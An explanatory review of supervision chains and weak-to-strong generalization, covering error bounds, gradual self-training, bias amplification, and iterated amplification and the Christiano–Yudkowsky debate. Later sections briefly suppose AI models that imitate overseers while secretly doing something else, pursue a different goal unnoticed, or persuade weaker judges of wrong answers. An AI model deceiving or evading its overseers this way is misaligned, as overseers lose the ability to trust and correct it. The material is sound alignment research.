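Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions a student beats its teacher by at least the amount they disagree:

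$$E_{\text{student}} \le E_{\text{teacher}} - D$$

Here $E$ is the average squared difference between a model's answers and the correct ones, and $D$ is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the teacher's. If the teacher's $E$ is 0.30 and $D$ is 0.10, the student's $E$ is at most 0.20.

The result needs four assumptions:

- The answers are numbers, and training minimizes squared error.
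- The student finds the best possible fit to the teacher's labels over all the data, not just a sample.
- The functions the student can learn form a convex set, meaning that a weighted average of any two of them is also in the set. This holds when finetuning adjusts only a final linear layer.
- The correct function is in that set.

The teacher can be wrong in any way. The proof treats functions as points in space, and training moves from the teacher to the nearest point in the student's set. Because the set is convex, the lines from that point to the teacher and to the correct function meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the teacher's squared distance from the correct function is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances, which is the inequality.

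If every student in a chain meets these conditions, the inequality applies at each link:

$$E_n \le E_1 - (D_2 + D_3 + \dots + D_n)$$

where $D_i$ is the disagreement between $M_i$ and its teacher. Error cannot rise at any link. A first teacher with an error of 0.30, followed by disagreements of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02, leads to a final error of at most 0.13.

A student that can reproduce its teacher exactly will do so, because that fits the labels best. It then matches its teacher on every label and gains nothing, so extra capacity does not help by itself. If each model could represent everything the previous one could, $M_1$'s errors would pass up the whole chain unchanged. A student improves on its teacher only if it cannot represent some of its teacher's errors, or if something such as early stopping keeps it from learning them.

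The guarantee also weakens when the student's set doesn't contain the correct function. If the best function in the set has a squared error of $\varepsilon$, Charikar and colleagues have to add a term of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ to the bound, plus others that shrink as the training sample grows. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, its square root is 0.1, so the bound can allow error to rise by much more than $\varepsilon$. These terms accumulate along a chain, and the intermediate models are the most likely to be too small for the task.

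In the linear setting that Li and Cai study, a student beats its teacher only if it filters out more of the teacher's error than it adds by being unable to represent part of the correct answer. If it removes 0.05 of squared error and adds 0.08, its error is 0.03 higher than its teacher's. The next model then trains on labels that contain an error $M_1$ never made.

### A middle step can help or hurt

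A chain can do worse than direct transfer even when error falls at every link. A simple two-dimensional illustration, which does not model any real experiment, shows how.

In this example, the correct function is at the origin, and each student's set is a line through it. The teacher is a point one unit away, so its squared error is 1. Training a student moves from the teacher to the nearest point on the student's line. This multiplies the squared error by the squared cosine of the angle between the student's line and the line from the origin to the teacher. The students' lines are convex and contain the correct function, so all of the theorem's assumptions hold. The final student's line is at 0 degrees.

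| Direction of the teacher's error | Intermediate model's line | Error after the middle step | Final error, chain | Final error, direct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30° | 60° | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 90° | 45° | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

In the top row, the intermediate model helps because the final student filters out more of its error than of the teacher's. The teacher's error points almost along the final student's line, so direct transfer keeps most of it and leaves the student with an error of 0.75. The intermediate model's error is also 0.75, but it points in a different direction, and the final student filters out three-quarters of it.

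In the bottom row, the final student cannot represent the teacher's error, so direct transfer removes it completely. The intermediate model halves the error but turns the remainder towards the final student's line, so the final student keeps half of what remains, or a quarter of the original error.

Using more, smaller steps can make this worse. If the lines are 9 degrees apart, so that the error goes from 90 degrees to 0 in ten links, the final squared error is 0.78. Each student is so similar to its teacher that it removes very little of the error, and the chain gradually turns an error the final student would have removed into one it keeps.

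Cases where a middle step hurts are not typical in this illustration. If the teacher's error is equally likely to point in any direction, direct transfer leaves an average squared error of 0.5, and adding the 45-degree line as a middle step reduces it to 0.25. A middle step hurts when most of $M_1$'s errors are ones the final student would reject by itself. Experimenters with ground truth could test for this by looking for mistakes that $M_1$ and the chained student both make but the directly trained student avoids.

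### What lets a classifier correct its teacher?

Filtering out part of an error makes sense for numerical answers but not for yes-or-no labels. For classification, Lang and colleagues show that a student can correct its teacher if mislabelled examples are close to correctly labelled ones and the student treats close examples alike. Suppose the teacher labels two close examples, such as paraphrases of the same review, and gets only one right. A student that gives both the same answer has to contradict one of the labels. Where most labels are right, the student fits them better by contradicting the wrong ones.

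For a student that always treats neighbouring examples alike, the bound is

$$\text{student's error} \le d + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the teacher's error rate, $d$ is the share of examples on which student and teacher disagree, and $c$ is the *expansion*, which measures how widely the correctly labelled examples neighbour the mislabelled ones. With $c = 0.8$, for example, any large enough group containing half of the correctly labelled examples has neighbours among more than 40% of the mislabelled ones. If the teacher is wrong on 20% of examples and the student disagrees with it on 15%, the student's error is at most $0.15 + 0.2 \times (1 - 1.2) = 0.11$.

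The result requires the teacher to be right more than half the time within each class, and it limits how much the student can disagree with the teacher. Disagreement raises this bound on the student's error because the student may be rejecting correct labels, whereas it lowers the bound from Charikar and colleagues.

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews, with a deliberately crude teacher that chose each label by counting the words "incredible" and "horrible". The student was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained text model. The table shows the student's worst results from five runs, along with a tighter version of the bound.

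| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expansion, $c$ | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Teacher's error | 11% | 33% |
| Disagreement | 12% | 29% |
| Bound on the student's error | 5% | 37% |
| Student's error | 4% | 35% |

The student removed more than half of the teacher's errors where expansion was high, but did slightly worse than the teacher where it was low. A single link can therefore reduce errors in one class and increase them in another, which an overall accuracy score would not show.

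The theorem does not carry over easily to the next link. Suppose an intermediate model treats neighbouring examples exactly alike. If it gets one review wrong, it also gets every neighbouring review of the same class wrong. It has corrected the isolated mistakes, but the remaining errors are in groups with no correct labels beside them. For the next student, $c$ is therefore 0, and the bound does not guarantee any correction.

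The next student can make further progress if it differs from the previous model in which examples it treats as close. For example, a larger model might learn in pretraining that a sarcastic review is closer to a complaint than to sincere praise, which would put correct labels near the remaining errors. The theorem allows any definition of closeness, but if successive models in a chain treat the same examples as close, most of the correction this theory describes should occur at the first link.

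### Is there a limit at each link or for the whole chain?

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu et al., 2025) proves a limit on how far a student can outdo its teacher in networks with random features and no pretraining. If squared error is scaled so that a model that always outputs zero has an error of 1, the student's error cannot be lower than the square of the teacher's. A teacher with an error of 0.1 can therefore produce a student with an error of 0.01 at best.

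Formulas that Oliveira and Paquette derive for the same kind of network suggest that this limit does not start afresh at every link. If it did, a third model could reach 0.0001 and errors would vanish quickly. The formulas divide the student's error into variance, which comes from the particular random features the teacher had, and bias, which includes whatever teachers of that size miss on average.

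Early stopping lets the student learn the main pattern in the labels before it learns much of the variance. But early stopping can only weaken parts of the signal, and the student has no other source for what the teacher missed. The same would be true of a second very wide student trained in the same way on the first one's outputs. Extending the formulas to several such students therefore shows that the first teacher's limit applies to the whole chain, so its error never falls below 0.01. This extension is a simple calculation, not a theorem in the paper, and it excludes the knowledge that a pretrained student could add.

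A chain may not reach that limit. Oliveira and Paquette find that stopping training at the right time achieves the full quadratic improvement when the target is a single simple pattern. When the target combines several patterns, each may need a different stopping time, and the improvement can be smaller. If training never stops, the student reproduces its teacher. Each link would therefore need its own stopping time, which experimenters usually find using ground truth.

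### Chained labelling with a model of fixed size

The closest established theory of chained labelling comes from gradual self-training, in which a model starts with correct labels for one kind of data and has to adapt as the data change. At each stage, the current model labels new examples, and a fresh model of the same kind trains on those labels. The data shift while the model's size stays fixed, which is the reverse of a supervision chain.

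In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) trained a classifier to sort portraits of American high-school seniors by gender. It learned from labelled photographs taken between 1905 and 1935, and scored 98% on other photographs from those years but 75% on photographs from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later photographs raised the 75% to 77%. When the classifier instead self-trained forwards in time through 14,000 unlabelled photographs from the years between, it scored 84%.

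So several short steps beat one long one here too. But the guarantee that Kumar and colleagues prove is far more pessimistic than this result:

$$L_{t+1} \le \frac{2}{1-\rho R}\,L_t + L^* + \text{sampling error}$$

The loss at stage $t$, $L_t$, ranges from 0 to 1 and penalizes both wrong answers and correct ones too close to the decision boundary. $L^*$ is the lowest loss any model of this kind could achieve on the new data. $\rho$ measures how far examples move between stages, and $1/R$ is the target distance between examples and the model's decision boundary. As long as $\rho R$ is below 1, most examples stay on the correct side.

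The fraction is at least 2 even for a tiny shift, so the loss may double at every step. Over $T$ steps, the bound multiplies the starting loss by this fraction to the power $T+1$. With a starting loss of 0.01, a fraction of 2 and no sampling error, the bound is 0.16 after three steps and 0.64 after five. After six steps, it exceeds 1 and no longer rules out any loss.

Errors can actually grow along a chain. Kumar and colleagues construct a sequence of datasets in which a starting loss of 0.01 grows to at least 0.16 after ten steps, even with unlimited unlabelled data. More examples labelled by the same model cannot stop that kind of growth, because the problem is the labels themselves. But if the starting model makes no errors and some model can separate the classes perfectly at every stage, unlimited data keep the loss at zero.

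Regularization, which restricts how closely a model can fit its labels, had a large effect in the experiments. Without it, the score fell from 84% to 77% on the portraits and from 88% to 46% on rotating images of handwritten digits. This is because an unrestricted model can just reproduce the labels it was trained on, a reason similar to the one in Charikar and colleagues' theorem.

*Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) gives a tighter bound that does not grow exponentially with the number of steps. The bound includes the total distance the data travel, and it implies a best number of steps, because too few leave large jumps and each extra step can add training error. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) adds that researchers who can construct the intermediate data should keep them close to the shortest path between the starting and final data.

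Neither bound gives numbers for a supervision chain. The factor of 2 comes from shifts in the data, which a chain may not have, and no stage of gradual self-training introduces a more capable model. The advice about the shortest path may not transfer either. In the two-dimensional illustration, the harmful line lay exactly halfway between the teacher's error and the final student's line, while the helpful one lay outside that range. A supervision chain can probably fail in the same way, though, because each student's training set depends on every earlier model's mistakes and nothing in the procedure corrects the labels.

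### Models that make the same mistakes

A student can correct its teacher's errors only if it doesn't share them, and neighbouring models in a chain may share many. The similarity measure that Goel and colleagues use adjusts for chance agreement. If two independent models are each right 90% of the time, they are both right or both wrong on 82% of examples. If two models with the same accuracy instead match on 91%, halfway between 82% and 100%, the simplest version of the measure is 0.5. The full version also uses the models' probabilities and distinguishes between different wrong answers.

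In the weak-to-strong experiments, the correlation between teacher-student similarity and the student's gain was −0.85. Much of this reflects differences in accuracy between teacher and student. Controlling for those differences reduced the correlation to −0.35, which is still statistically significant. The experiments do not establish causation, because nobody has a way to make a model less similar to another without also changing its abilities.

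The team also divided the test examples by whether the teacher was right and whether the same student model, trained on ground truth, was right. On examples that the teacher got wrong but the ground-truth student got right, the weakly trained student scored 71.9%. The other 28.1% include the errors it could have learned from its teacher, which a chain might pass on. On examples that the teacher got right but the ground-truth student got wrong, the weakly trained student scored 42.2%. A weak model can therefore get examples right that a larger one gets wrong, and an intermediate model could contribute knowledge of its own as well as passing on $M_1$'s.

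Taking each model from a different family might reduce the overlap, but perhaps not by enough. Goel and colleagues found that models become more similar as they become more capable, even when they come from different developers. An error that persists to the top of a chain could therefore be hard to notice, because all the models available to check it would tend to agree.

### Can a small bias become a large one?

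So far, a systematic error has at worst passed from model to model at about the same size. Pope, summarizing work with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler, argues that repeated training can also enlarge it. In his example, a language model with a slight prejudice against some group filters its successor's training data by removing texts it rates as factually implausible. It removes more of the favourable texts about the group than of the hostile ones. The successor learns from this skewed data, becomes more prejudiced, and skews the next model's data further.

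Pope extends the argument to beliefs, political attitudes and writing style. Any mild preference could grow if each model uses it to choose or rewrite the next model's data. Pope gives reasons to expect this but does not measure the effect over successive models.

Such a loop is less likely in a plain supervision chain, because $M_1$ does not select $M_2$'s pretraining data and researchers supply the examples that $M_2$ labels. But if the chain uses a filter to select labels, one stage can shape the next stage's data. If a trust filter were slightly more likely to keep one kind of answer, later students would be trained on more answers of that kind, and the filters trained on those students' answers might be too.

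Hard labels can amplify a bias even without selection. Suppose $M_1$ assigns 55% probability to one answer to an ambiguous question. If it labels thousands of such questions with its most probable answer, $M_2$ is trained only on that answer and may come to give it almost 100% after a single link. Passing on the full probabilities would preserve the 55%, but Kumar and colleagues found that converting probabilities to hard labels was essential for gradual self-training. This conversion can remove a teacher's harmless uncertainty, but it can also exaggerate the teacher's biases.

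Whether repeated training preserves or erodes a behaviour may depend on details of the procedure. Yi, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Reliability-Safety Bounds and Finite-Alignment Dynamics in AI Knowledge Distillation*, study a highly simplified model that either answers or refuses each request, and measure how well it distinguishes harmless requests from hazardous ones. When each student starts from the previous generation, their equations predict a sharp transition between losing this ability over the generations and passing it on stably. They compare the trade-off between answering and refusing with data from real language models, but the predictions for many generations remain untested.

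### Returning to the first supervisor or to the truth

One way to stop drift is to keep the first supervisor involved at every link. Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Recursive Meta-Distillation*, analyse a sequence in which each student learns from a mixture of the first teacher, with weight $w$, and the previous student, with weight $1-w$. If $D_g$ is the distance between generation $g$ and the first teacher, and imperfect training adds up to $\varepsilon$ each time, then

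$$D_{g+1} \le (1-w)\,D_g + \varepsilon$$

and the distance settles at no more than $\varepsilon/w$. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $w = 0.2$, it stays within 0.1 in the long run. Without the first teacher, ten generations could add 0.2, and the total could keep growing. Flouro and Chadwick treat this growth as inevitable, although errors from different generations could also cancel. They report no experiments.

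Methods that anchor later models to the first teacher aim to preserve a good teacher's answers. In a supervision chain, the first teacher is the weakest model, so staying close to it also preserves its mistakes. Suppose $M_3$ correctly assigns a 60% probability that a sarcastic review is negative, while $M_1$ assigns only 5%. A mixture with one-fifth of the weight on $M_1$ gives 49%, which flips the label back to positive. Anchoring makes more sense where the first supervisor's judgment defines the goal, as with a preferred style, than where later models are more accurate.

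Adding correct labels partway up the chain avoids this conflict. If errors doubled at every link, they would grow 64-fold over six links. Training the model halfway up on enough correct labels would remove the errors it inherited, and any errors it still made would grow eightfold over the last three links.

The correct labels have to go to reviews that $M_1$ mislabeled, though. If people check a random tenth of $M_1$'s labels, they will correct about ten of the 100 sarcastic reviews, and $M_2$ will still be trained on about 90 with the wrong label. Checking only reviews on which $M_1$ and a later model disagree would be a better use of the same effort. But Li and Cai show that comparing weak supervisors reveals only how their errors differ, not the error they share, so people must also check some reviews on which the models agree.

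Deciding which weak supervisors would help a student may take a manageable number of correct answers. Li and Cai measured this number in simulations, allowing a 10% chance of any mistake. About 100 answers were enough when all the decisions depended on the same missing information, even for 256 decisions. When each depended on different information, the number needed rose from 175 for two decisions to 749 for 256. These figures come from artificial data with chosen noise levels, and deciding whether a link helps is easier than repairing it.

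Rare errors take the most random checks to find. If a type of mistake affects one example in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. Even if the sample contains one, correcting it gives the next student only one correct label, while the other mistakes of that type stay in the training data.

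## How does a supervision chain relate to iterated amplification?

A supervision chain shares with iterated amplification the central idea of training a model only slightly more capable than its supervisor, then using that model to help supervise the next. Iterated amplification improves the supervisor before each training step by letting a person work with copies of the current model. A plain chain leaves each teacher as it is and relies for improvement on what the larger student has already learned.

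### Where the idea came from

Burns and colleagues describe bootstrapping as a long-standing idea in alignment, citing sources that include two posts by Paul Christiano. They date the posts to 2018 and 2019, when the posts reappeared on the AI Alignment Forum, but Christiano first published them in December 2014 and October 2016.

The 2014 post is about an assistant that takes whatever action its overseer would rate most highly, which works best if the overseer is very smart. Christiano proposes that a weak agent can oversee a slightly smarter one by thinking for a long time, and the smarter one can then oversee the next. In his example, a person called Hugh rates the actions of an assistant called Arthur and can consult another copy of Arthur before giving a rating, so Hugh becomes a better overseer as Arthur learns.

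Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2016) turns this into a more precise problem. A policy is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. Given a policy $A$, the task is to build a better policy, $A^+$, from many copies of $A$ and a person's thinking. A policy is *reachable* from $A$ if a series of policies leads from $A$ to it, each no better than the amplified version of the one before. Ideally, every useful policy would be reachable from one that does nothing.

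Christiano writes in the same post that he used to call this process "bootstrapping" but found the term too broad. The OpenAI team later used the term for a procedure without amplification. Pace and Bird Concept, in *Iterated Amplification*, describe the approach as using each new AI to build a slightly smarter one that is still aligned, which would also cover a supervision chain. But in Christiano's version, $A^+$ has to be better than $A$ before the next model learns from it, whereas in a plain chain $M_2$ learns from the unaided answers of $M_1$.

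### How iterated amplification works

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give a full training procedure. A person, $H$, trains a model, $X$, to answer questions:

1. $H$ receives a question and thinks of a smaller question that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of $X$ answers the smaller question.
3. $H$ asks further questions, which can depend on the earlier answers, up to a fixed number.
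4. $H$ combines what the copies said into an answer to the original question.
5. $X$ trains to give that answer directly, with no help and no smaller questions.

At first, $X$ answers at random, so it can learn only what $H$ can answer alone. Once $X$ has learned those answers, $H$ can use them to answer slightly harder questions, and $X$ learns these next. If all goes well, $X$ ends up approximating a very large team of people working together, although it may not solve problems in the same way, because training discards the smaller questions and $X$ can learn shortcuts.

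A person could not take part in every round, so a second model learns to imitate how $H$ splits questions and combines answers, and then produces most of the training data. It should need far fewer examples than $X$ because it never has to solve a whole problem, but it has to keep learning because the answers it receives from $X$ keep changing.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines the basic loop the same way, as repeatedly training a model to imitate a person who has access to that model. It also discusses a version where the person and the current model together periodically inspect the model being trained. In both descriptions, one model goes through many rounds of training, whereas a supervision chain introduces a larger pretrained model at every link.

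According to OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the method assumes that people can break a task into clear parts and can do very small instances of it themselves. For example, nobody can check every detail of a large network's security, but a person could divide the job into considering attacks on servers, attacks on routers, and interactions between the two. A very small instance of the task would be judging whether a single line in a log file looks suspicious.

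### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the procedure on five artificial tasks with known answers. A short program replaced the person. It could split a question and combine the answers, but could not solve the full problem efficiently. The last column shows how many times the team queried this program during training.

| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Consultations |
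| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permutation powering | Where is an item after the same shuffle is repeated $k$ times? | Ask about half the shuffles, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined by other variables? | Ask for the values of those variables | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that fit a pattern? | Fill the first gap in the pattern with 0, then with 1 | 10,000 |
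| Union find | Which label belongs to the group containing this point? | Find a point closer to the label, then ask about that one | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far apart are two points in a network? | Find the first step, then ask for the remaining distance | 24,000 |

The program can find where an item is after 40 shuffles, for instance, by querying $X$ for its position after 20, then querying $X$ again for where an item starting from that position would be after 20 more. The program can also look up basic facts, such as where a single shuffle sends an item, and these answers are always correct. So some ground truth enters at every level of difficulty, while a plain chain uses it only to train $M_1$.

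Problems started at size 8 and grew to size 64. The difficulty increased whenever $X$ correctly predicted at least 85% of the answers it was training on. Those answers came from the amplified system, so the team could decide when to increase the difficulty without using the true answers.

Amplification learned all five tasks. Compared with training the same kind of model on correct answers, it took at most modestly more training steps and about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 consultations per task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

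Errors can still build up from level to level, because each combined answer depends on several smaller answers being correct, and $X$ then imitates the combined answer imperfectly. Suppose $X$ is wrong on 1% of questions about two or three shuffles, its errors are independent, and imitation adds 1 percentage point at each level. Its error rate would be about 3% for four to seven shuffles, and 28% for 32 to 63.

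The actual losses between levels were small, probably in part because $X$ kept training on questions of every difficulty. When it improved on easy questions, the training answers for hard ones improved too. In a supervision chain, by contrast, $M_3$ trains on a fixed set of labels, so it would not benefit from later improvements to $M_2$.

These experiments show that the training loop can be stable without an outside measure of success. As Christiano and colleagues point out, the experiments are not evidence that people can split useful real-world questions into smaller ones. The training questions also have to include every smaller question that the splitting produces. That was easy to arrange here, but in a realistic task the designer would have to ensure it.

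### The same question under both methods

We can compare the two methods using an example question from *Capability amplification*: which dissolves better in water, table salt or table sugar? Suppose the first model doesn't know.

With amplification, the person asks how to measure solubility, then how much of each substance dissolves in a litre of water. The model can answer these questions, and gives 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar. The person concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. The next model is trained to give this answer immediately, along with the answers to many similar questions. In a later round, the person can combine such comparisons, perhaps to rank many substances.

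In a plain chain, $M_1$ guesses, and its label for this question might be "salt". Nobody asks $M_1$ for the two quantities, even though it could give both correctly. $M_2$ then trains on that label and thousands of others. If most of the labels are right and $M_2$ learned in pretraining that sugar is more soluble, it may answer "sugar" to a similar question in the next set. If it doesn't, the next chance to correct the error comes with $M_3$.

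The methods therefore have different limits. Amplification can reach answers that none of the models knew at the start, but only if someone can assemble them from smaller answers. Christiano uses the term *obstruction* for a barrier that amplification can't cross. One possible case, which he thought sounded hard, is writing a good textbook on general relativity with a team of people who each work for a single day and have never learned calculus. No member would have time to understand the theory, so the understanding would have to be spread across the team.

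A chain could get past this barrier if the larger model had already learned general relativity. A chain also needs no method for splitting up the work, which may be why it was easy to try on chess, where finding a good move is hard to divide into independent questions. But if no model in the chain knows the answer, the procedure does nothing to work it out.

This contrast is sharpest with the 2018 version of amplification, which started from an untrained model. A pretrained model could also bring its own knowledge to amplification. Burns and colleagues consider scalable oversight (methods that help people supervise models) and weak-to-strong generalization complementary, because scalable oversight improves the supervision and weak-to-strong generalization tries to get more out of the available supervision.

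### Recursive reward modelling

Jan Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling in 2018. A person judges an agent's work, a reward model learns to predict these judgments, and the agent trains to earn a high predicted reward. Agents trained this way then help the person judge the next agent, whose task is harder.

On the solubility question, the new agent would first give its own answer. Helpers would look up the two quantities, and the person would use them to score the answer. Like amplification, this method strengthens the supervisor before each step. But the agent doesn't have to copy the supervisor's answer, so it can use knowledge or intuition that the person and the helpers lack. In this respect, the method is closer to a supervision chain.

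| | Plain chain | Iterated amplification | Recursive reward modelling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help for the supervisor | None | Copies of the current model answer parts of the question | Earlier agents help to judge the work |
| What the new model learns from | The teacher's answers | The combined answers | Scores for its own work |
| Main source of ability beyond the supervisor's | Pretraining | Splitting and combining | The agent's own search for work that scores well |

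Christiano sees this freedom as both an advantage and a risk. People can judge a plan by its results even if they could not have recognized it as good in advance. But a group of weaker agents then has to keep a stronger one in check, and results that look good may hide something harmful. He suggests also evaluating plans before the agent carries them out. Christiano and colleagues expected that many important uses of amplification would learn a reward from the amplified system instead of copying its answers, so the boundary between the two methods is not sharp.

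### Does alignment survive repetition?

The argument for all these methods resembles a proof by induction. If the first system is aligned, and each aligned system can produce a slightly more capable aligned successor, the last one should be aligned too. Most of the dispute is about the step from one system to the next.

Christiano himself pointed out in 2016 that failures can compound over rounds of amplification. Suppose an amplified answer depends on ten smaller answers, each with a 1% chance of being bad, and one bad answer spoils the result. The combined answer is bad 9.6% of the time. If a model learns to copy this system and the next round combines ten of its answers, the failure rate rises to 63%, and after a third round failure is almost certain.

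His proposed remedy, reliability amplification, has three copies of a model discuss a decision, suggest one action each and vote on which actions they approve of. If each copy independently fails 1% of the time, two or more fail together only 0.03% of the time, but exactly one fails about 3% of the time. If the good copies can't tell that the failed copy's suggestion is bad and the group chooses at random, the overall failure rate is back to 1%. The scheme therefore needs good copies to recognize good suggestions more often than chance.

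Voting also leaves each copy less time for the actual problem, so it costs some capability. Suppose one round of amplification raises capability by $\Delta'$ and multiplies the failure rate by $R'$, while one round of voting lowers capability by $\Delta$ and divides the failure rate by $R$. Alternating them makes progress if

$$\frac{\Delta'}{\log R'} > \frac{\Delta}{\log R}$$

For example, if amplification adds 5 units of capability and makes failures 100 times as common, and each vote removes 2 units and makes failures a tenth as common, two votes restore the original reliability and leave a net capability gain of 1 unit. Christiano thought the condition was plausible but far from certain.

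The vote helps only with occasional failures. If each copy has a 90% chance of getting a particular question wrong in the same way, a majority of three gets it wrong 97% of the time. Christiano treated failures on such questions as a separate problem, which he called security amplification. Voting can also fail if a bad copy is much more capable than the others and finds a harmful suggestion that they cannot recognize as harmful.

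Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a broader set of objections in May 2018. He argued that a system made of aligned parts is not necessarily aligned. If thousands of well-meaning people each carry out one small step of a calculation, none of them may know what the whole calculation does, and their good intentions can't influence it. He doubted that agents who could learn some algebra in a day could together invent an advanced method for training neural networks, unless they were running a program they did not understand.

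Christiano agreed that aligned parts are not enough. He claimed that misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimization. The plan was to start with weak agents that don't optimize in these ways, combine them without introducing such optimization, and repeat. He thought the remaining disagreement was about how far difficult thinking can be split into parts, and that experiments on simple tasks could help settle it.

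Yudkowsky's next concern was imitation. A perfect copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the original, which he found the most interesting part of the approach. But real training produces imperfect copies, and their safety depends on how they are imperfect. A copy that is slightly less clever than the person could still be safe, while one that merely passes for the person might differ in any way people can't detect. He compared this to checking a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. It is easy to confirm that the program solves the puzzle, but much harder to show that it does nothing else, such as secretly sending radio signals.

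He also argued that a model able to imitate people closely enough would already be very powerful, so developers would need to control a dangerous system before the process could begin. Christiano accepted that his plan could not rely on perfect imitation. Instead, he wanted to have a smarter overseer examine each model's reasoning and to use training methods that prevent catastrophic failures on unusual inputs. He called both hard problems, and said that a proof that either was impossible would largely convince him the plan was doomed.

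In a later exchange, Christiano gave alignment methods a more than one in three chance of continuing to work as AI systems grow. He understood Yudkowsky to be over 90% confident that they would not. Christiano later wrote that iterated amplification was still a plausible way to train very capable systems, but he expected limits on what the resulting models could do. By then, it seemed to him that the models' own capability limited how large a tree of smaller questions they could use.

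### Which objections apply to a plain chain?

Combining many answers makes failures more likely in amplification, but this doesn't happen in a plain chain, where each label comes from a single model. Errors spread through a chain when students imitate them, though independent mistakes may cancel out when a student learns from many labels. Systematic mistakes affect both methods. Having several copies of $M_2$ vote on sarcastic reviews wouldn't help if they had all learned the same wrong rule.

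Yudkowsky's objection about aligned parts also doesn't apply directly, since a chain has no team working on a problem that none of its members understands. But in amplification, the person, or a model imitating the person, decides how to use the smaller answers in every round, whereas the original supervisor in a plain chain has no further influence after the first link. Its intentions reach $M_4$ only through labels that $M_2$ and $M_3$ wrote.

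Imperfect imitation is a more serious problem for supervision chains than for iterated amplification. Iterated amplification, at least in its 2018 form, aims to train a model that closely copies a trusted system. In a supervision chain, a student that copies its teacher perfectly does not improve on it, so the method works only if the student departs from the teacher's labels. On chess puzzles, researchers can check whether those departures are improvements. Where nobody knows the answers, a student that corrects its teacher and one that pursues a different goal could look the same.

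One participant in the debate raised the related objection that an overseer could perform well on most models it inspects and still miss a flaw in the one that matters. Christiano replied that the overseer should inspect the current model repeatedly, so that failing on it would lower the average. A chain has no inspection step, and it can have a high PGR despite errors on a small group of important questions.

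Yudkowsky also argued that if people know how to do something, they can usually do it directly, and a long series of small steps adds little. The chess results are a modest counterexample, because several short steps outperformed one long one, but they concern only accuracy on puzzles. None of the chain experiments tested whether a model's goals are preserved across several links. The two that came closest to a question of values found a limited benefit for harmlessness and no benefit for reward modelling.

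### Chains with strengthened teachers

A supervision chain can be combined with iterated amplification by improving each teacher's answers before the student trains on them. The improvement need not be large. Christiano and colleagues point out that if ten copies of a model working together did only 10% better than one, their answers would still be a useful training signal.

*EnsemW2S* (2024) builds a stronger teacher from several weak models. It trains them in sequence on data labelled at a human level, then combines their predictions token by token to write answers for a stronger student. The paper reports that the student improves significantly on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data.

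An ensemble helps more when its members make different mistakes. If three models are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no task and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the vote is still right only 70% of the time. Ensembles may therefore help less higher up a chain, since Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

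Debate would strengthen the teacher in another way. Two copies of a model argue for different answers, and a weaker judge decides between them. In a chain, two copies of $M_3$ could debate the solubility question before $M_2$ labels it. One could cite the 2 kilograms of sugar that dissolve in a litre, and $M_2$ would only have to judge the argument. Unlike an ensemble of weak models, debate lets the teacher use the student's knowledge. But the more capable student could also persuade the teacher of a wrong answer, much as Christiano worried that a bad copy could sway a vote.

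No published experiment seems to use an ensemble or a debate to strengthen every teacher in a chain of more than one link. *EnsemW2S* describes a transfer from a group of weak models to a strong student. The filtered chess chain is the closest multi-link example, but its filter only discards answers that are probably wrong and can't supply a better answer to a question the teacher got wrong.

The earlier score recurrence gives a rough idea of what such an experiment might find. With ceilings of 30, 45, 60 and 75 and a PGR of 0.5 per step, the plain chain finished at 61.9. If some method added 4 points to each teacher's score before that teacher labelled any data, the chain would finish at 65.4, a gain of 3.5 points, while direct transfer with the same help would gain 2 points.

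More than half of the chain's gain would come from strengthening the last teacher, because each later student passes on only half of any earlier improvement. This estimate assumes that the stronger labels are as easy to learn from as ordinary ones, and that the same method works equally well at every link. People are also least able to check the last teacher's answers.

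## Could a chain extend human supervision to systems beyond human ability?

Nobody has shown that a chain could extend human supervision beyond human ability. Every chain described so far started from a small model and ended with one that people could still test. If the first supervisor is a person and the last student is more capable than anyone, people have no known correct answers for checking whether the chain worked. Experimenters have also relied on such answers to make chains work.

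### Beyond the last checkable answer

Suppose a person labels yes-or-no questions for $M_2$ and gets 80% of them right, though nobody knows this figure. After training, $M_2$ disagrees with the person on 10% of the questions. Its accuracy is 90% if it is right in all of those cases and 70% if it is wrong in all of them, but the person sees the same amount of disagreement either way. If $M_3$ then disagrees with $M_2$ on 10% of the questions, its accuracy could be anywhere from 60% to 100%.

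PGR can't narrow this range, because calculating it requires the student's score and ceiling. The most worrying errors are also the hardest to detect. In the 2024 harmlessness experiments, many of the student's losses were on examples outside its first teacher's knowledge.

Without correct answers, nobody can tune the training either. On language tasks, Burns and colleagues needed ground truth to stop training at the best point, which added 15 percentage points of PGR. When they instead chose the stopping point by agreement with the weak labels, as a real supervisor could, they gained only about 5 of those points. For large gaps between teacher and student, adding an auxiliary confidence loss cut the advantage of ground-truth stopping over weak-label stopping from 15 points to roughly 5. Methods that need little tuning would therefore be especially valuable in a chain where nobody has the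 correct answers.

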